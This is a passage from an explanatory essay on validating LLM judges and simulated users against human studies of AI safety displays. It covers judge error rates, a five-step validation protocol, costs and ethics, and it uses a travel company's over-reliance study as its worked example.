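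Lee and colleagues accept this loss of precision because their correction still works when false claims are more or less common in the labeled replies than in the new ones. However, the correction requires the judge to make the same kinds of mistakes on both sets. A new display could change those mistakes, for example by leading staff to write more cautious replies that are harder for the judge to classify.

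Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, found a case in which such errors differed between conditions. GPT-4o counted the facts mentioned in simulated group discussions, and a person also counted them in some of the discussions. In five discussions simulated with a Mistral model, the two counts differed by only 0.2 facts on average. But GPT-4o counted too many facts in one condition and too few in the other, which changed the difference between conditions by about 1.2 facts. Five discussions are too few to show how common this is, but the company should have people check replies from every display and compare the judge's errors across displays.

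### Checking whether a proxy detects the effect

Before the company uses a model instead of people in its next study, it should check whether the model would have predicted this study's result. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) compared models with people on 20 datasets, found that agreement varied widely, and recommended checking a model against human judgments from the same task before using it. Shao and colleagues propose also checking whether a "model" that always predicts no effect would pass the same test.

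They reanalyzed GPT-4's predictions for 156 effects from the survey experiments mentioned earlier. They counted a prediction as a pass if it was reliably within 0.2 standard deviations of the effect in people. GPT-4 passed 58 times, but predicting zero would also have passed on 42 of those 58 effects (72%). The real effects were so small that a wide range of predictions counted as correct.

GPT-4 still had some ability to predict effects. It passed on 16 effects where a prediction of zero failed, whereas a model that didn't respond to the treatments would be expected to pass on fewer than two such effects.

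Shao and colleagues also used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to simulate an experiment in which Americans read that 79% of the country thinks people should try to fight global warming. The message barely changed people's intentions to speak out, and the simulation matched that result. But the message raised people's estimates of how much others support climate action by 0.351 standard deviations, compared with 0.065 in the simulation. Checking only intentions would have made the simulation look accurate.

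Their protocol has five steps, which the travel company could apply as follows:

1. Choose the effect to predict and the largest acceptable error before running the simulation. Here, the effect is the change in over-reliance.
2. Calculate from the human data which margins could give a meaningful result. If over-reliance fell by 10 points, with a standard error of 3.6, no simulation could pass with a margin below about 5.9 points, because the human result is too uncertain. With a margin above about 15.9 points, even a prediction of no effect would pass.
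3. Run the simulation and compare it with the human result. With a margin of 10 points and a very large simulation, the predicted fall would have to be between about 6 and 14 points.
4. Check separately that the simulated users respond to the display, and that the outcome has room to change.
5. Report every outcome, including those the model got wrong.

Passing this test once would be encouraging, but the company would need similar results for several other designs before trusting the model to choose between new ones.

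A cheaper approach is to compare simulated complaints with real ones. *Proxy-Validated LLM UX Micro-Simulations* (Maiorano, 2026) had models describe problems users might have with an interface, then compared the topics with those in app reviews, support messages and software bug reports. On a scale where 1 means identical, the overlap with reviews of Gojek, an Indonesian app, was 0.128, and such estimates changed considerably when Maiorano resampled the data. Maiorano recommends the method only for early decisions and doesn't claim that it predicts whether people will complete a task. It would be even less useful for studying over-reliance, because people don't complain about errors they haven't noticed.

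### Practical objections to testing people

Human studies cost more than simulations, but the difference may be small compared with the cost of a product. If a fifth of participants drop out, the travel company has to recruit about 490 people to finish with 393. At about $17 an hour, the rate Liu and colleagues paid, five half-hour sessions per person would cost about $20,000 in total, not counting platform fees or the cost of building and running the study. That is reasonable for a warning that millions of people will see, but not for every change to a button. The company could follow the FDA's approach and reserve large studies for changes that affect serious mistakes.

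A stronger objection is that a human study is slow, so the AI system may change before it ends. Saving the drafts in advance keeps the comparison fair, but the result may still be out of date. The company can recalculate the benefit for a new model. If the new model is wrong 2% of the time instead of 10%, the same 10-point fall in over-reliance prevents 0.2 mistakes per 100 drafts instead of one. This assumes that people accept right and wrong drafts at the same rates as before. They may check less as the system improves, so the company should repeat a small part of the study after a major update.

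Simulations also become outdated, because replacing the model that plays the user can change the results, as it did in the customer-service tests. A company that updates its judge or simulated users has to check them against people again.

Paid online participants may also differ from the product's users. Random assignment makes the comparison fair within the study, but it doesn't make the participants representative. Suppose highlighting reduces over-reliance by 15 points among beginners and 5 points among experienced staff. A study in which 80% of participants are beginners will find an effect of 13 points, but a company where 20% of users are beginners will get 7. The travel company can recruit its own support staff. The maker of a public chatbot could recruit from its users, or measure the effect in each group and weight the results by that group's share of its users. Simulated users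 don't solve this problem, because the company would need data on each group to check that the simulation represents it correctly.

Some participants may secretly use another AI system to do the work. If 20% in every group did this and their results didn't depend on the display, a true 10-point effect would appear as 8 points, and the company would need over 50% more people to detect it. Having participants work inside the product, which records their clicks and pasted text, is safer than sending them a questionnaire. Supervising some sessions in person would help the company estimate how common the problem is. But if staff normally use a second AI system to check drafts, banning it would make the study less realistic.

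The most serious objection to a human study is that it could harm people. Researchers can make a dangerous command harmless or intercept a false reply before it reaches a customer, but they can't do the same for a message that upsets a lonely person talking to a companion chatbot. An ethics board should review any study that uses such messages, and researchers should start with people at low risk, agree in advance when to stop, and have support available.

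If every study excluded vulnerable people, nobody would know how the message affects them. The FDA asks device makers to include people whose condition limits what they can do, such as people with diabetes who have damaged eyesight. It also recommends testing a device in simulated conditions before real ones. A model can help at that early stage by identifying wording that might distress someone, but finding none doesn't show that the message is safe. Releasing the message without a study would expose vulnerable users to the same risk, and the company might never find out that the message had harmed them.

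### Where models fit into the work

Models are most useful before the human study starts. A model judge can look for the kinds of faults described earlier, which the developer can confirm directly. Any faults the judge misses may still turn up when people try the design.

Researchers can also pilot a study with simulated participants. Hullman and colleagues suggest using them to find problems such as instructions that people might misunderstand. A pilot can also reveal that the software assigned someone to the wrong display or failed to record a reply. But simulated participants' scores are a poor guide to how hard people will find the task. In the simulated discussions that Shao and colleagues studied, Claude Sonnet 5.5 groups without a facilitator already mentioned an average of 27.2 of 30 facts. That left too little room for the 2.9-fact improvement that a facilitator produced among people.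 A researcher who relied on that pilot might have abandoned a task that worked well in a human study.

Using a model judge to choose which designs to test is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weaker. The company can't afford to recruit 355 people for each of fifty candidate displays. If a judge's scores had a correlation of 0.5 with the displays' true effects, the highest-scoring display would on average be about 1.1 standard deviations better than a typical one. With a correlation of 0.2, it would be less than half a standard deviation better. Either improvement could be worth the few dollars that judging costs, as long as people then test the chosen displays. None of the studies described earlier measured this correlation for safety warnings.

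The human test also protects against effects that exist only in the simulation. In the psychology and management studies that Hullman and colleagues discuss, models produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that weren't significant in people. A model that shows an effect for almost every design might still rank the designs usefully, but it can't reliably show that none of them works.

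The company should therefore test several of the displays the judge ranked highest, along with a few it ranked low. If it tests only the high-ranked displays, it won't learn whether the judge's scores predict how well a display works with people. If the low-ranked displays do just as well, the company can stop using the judge to choose designs.
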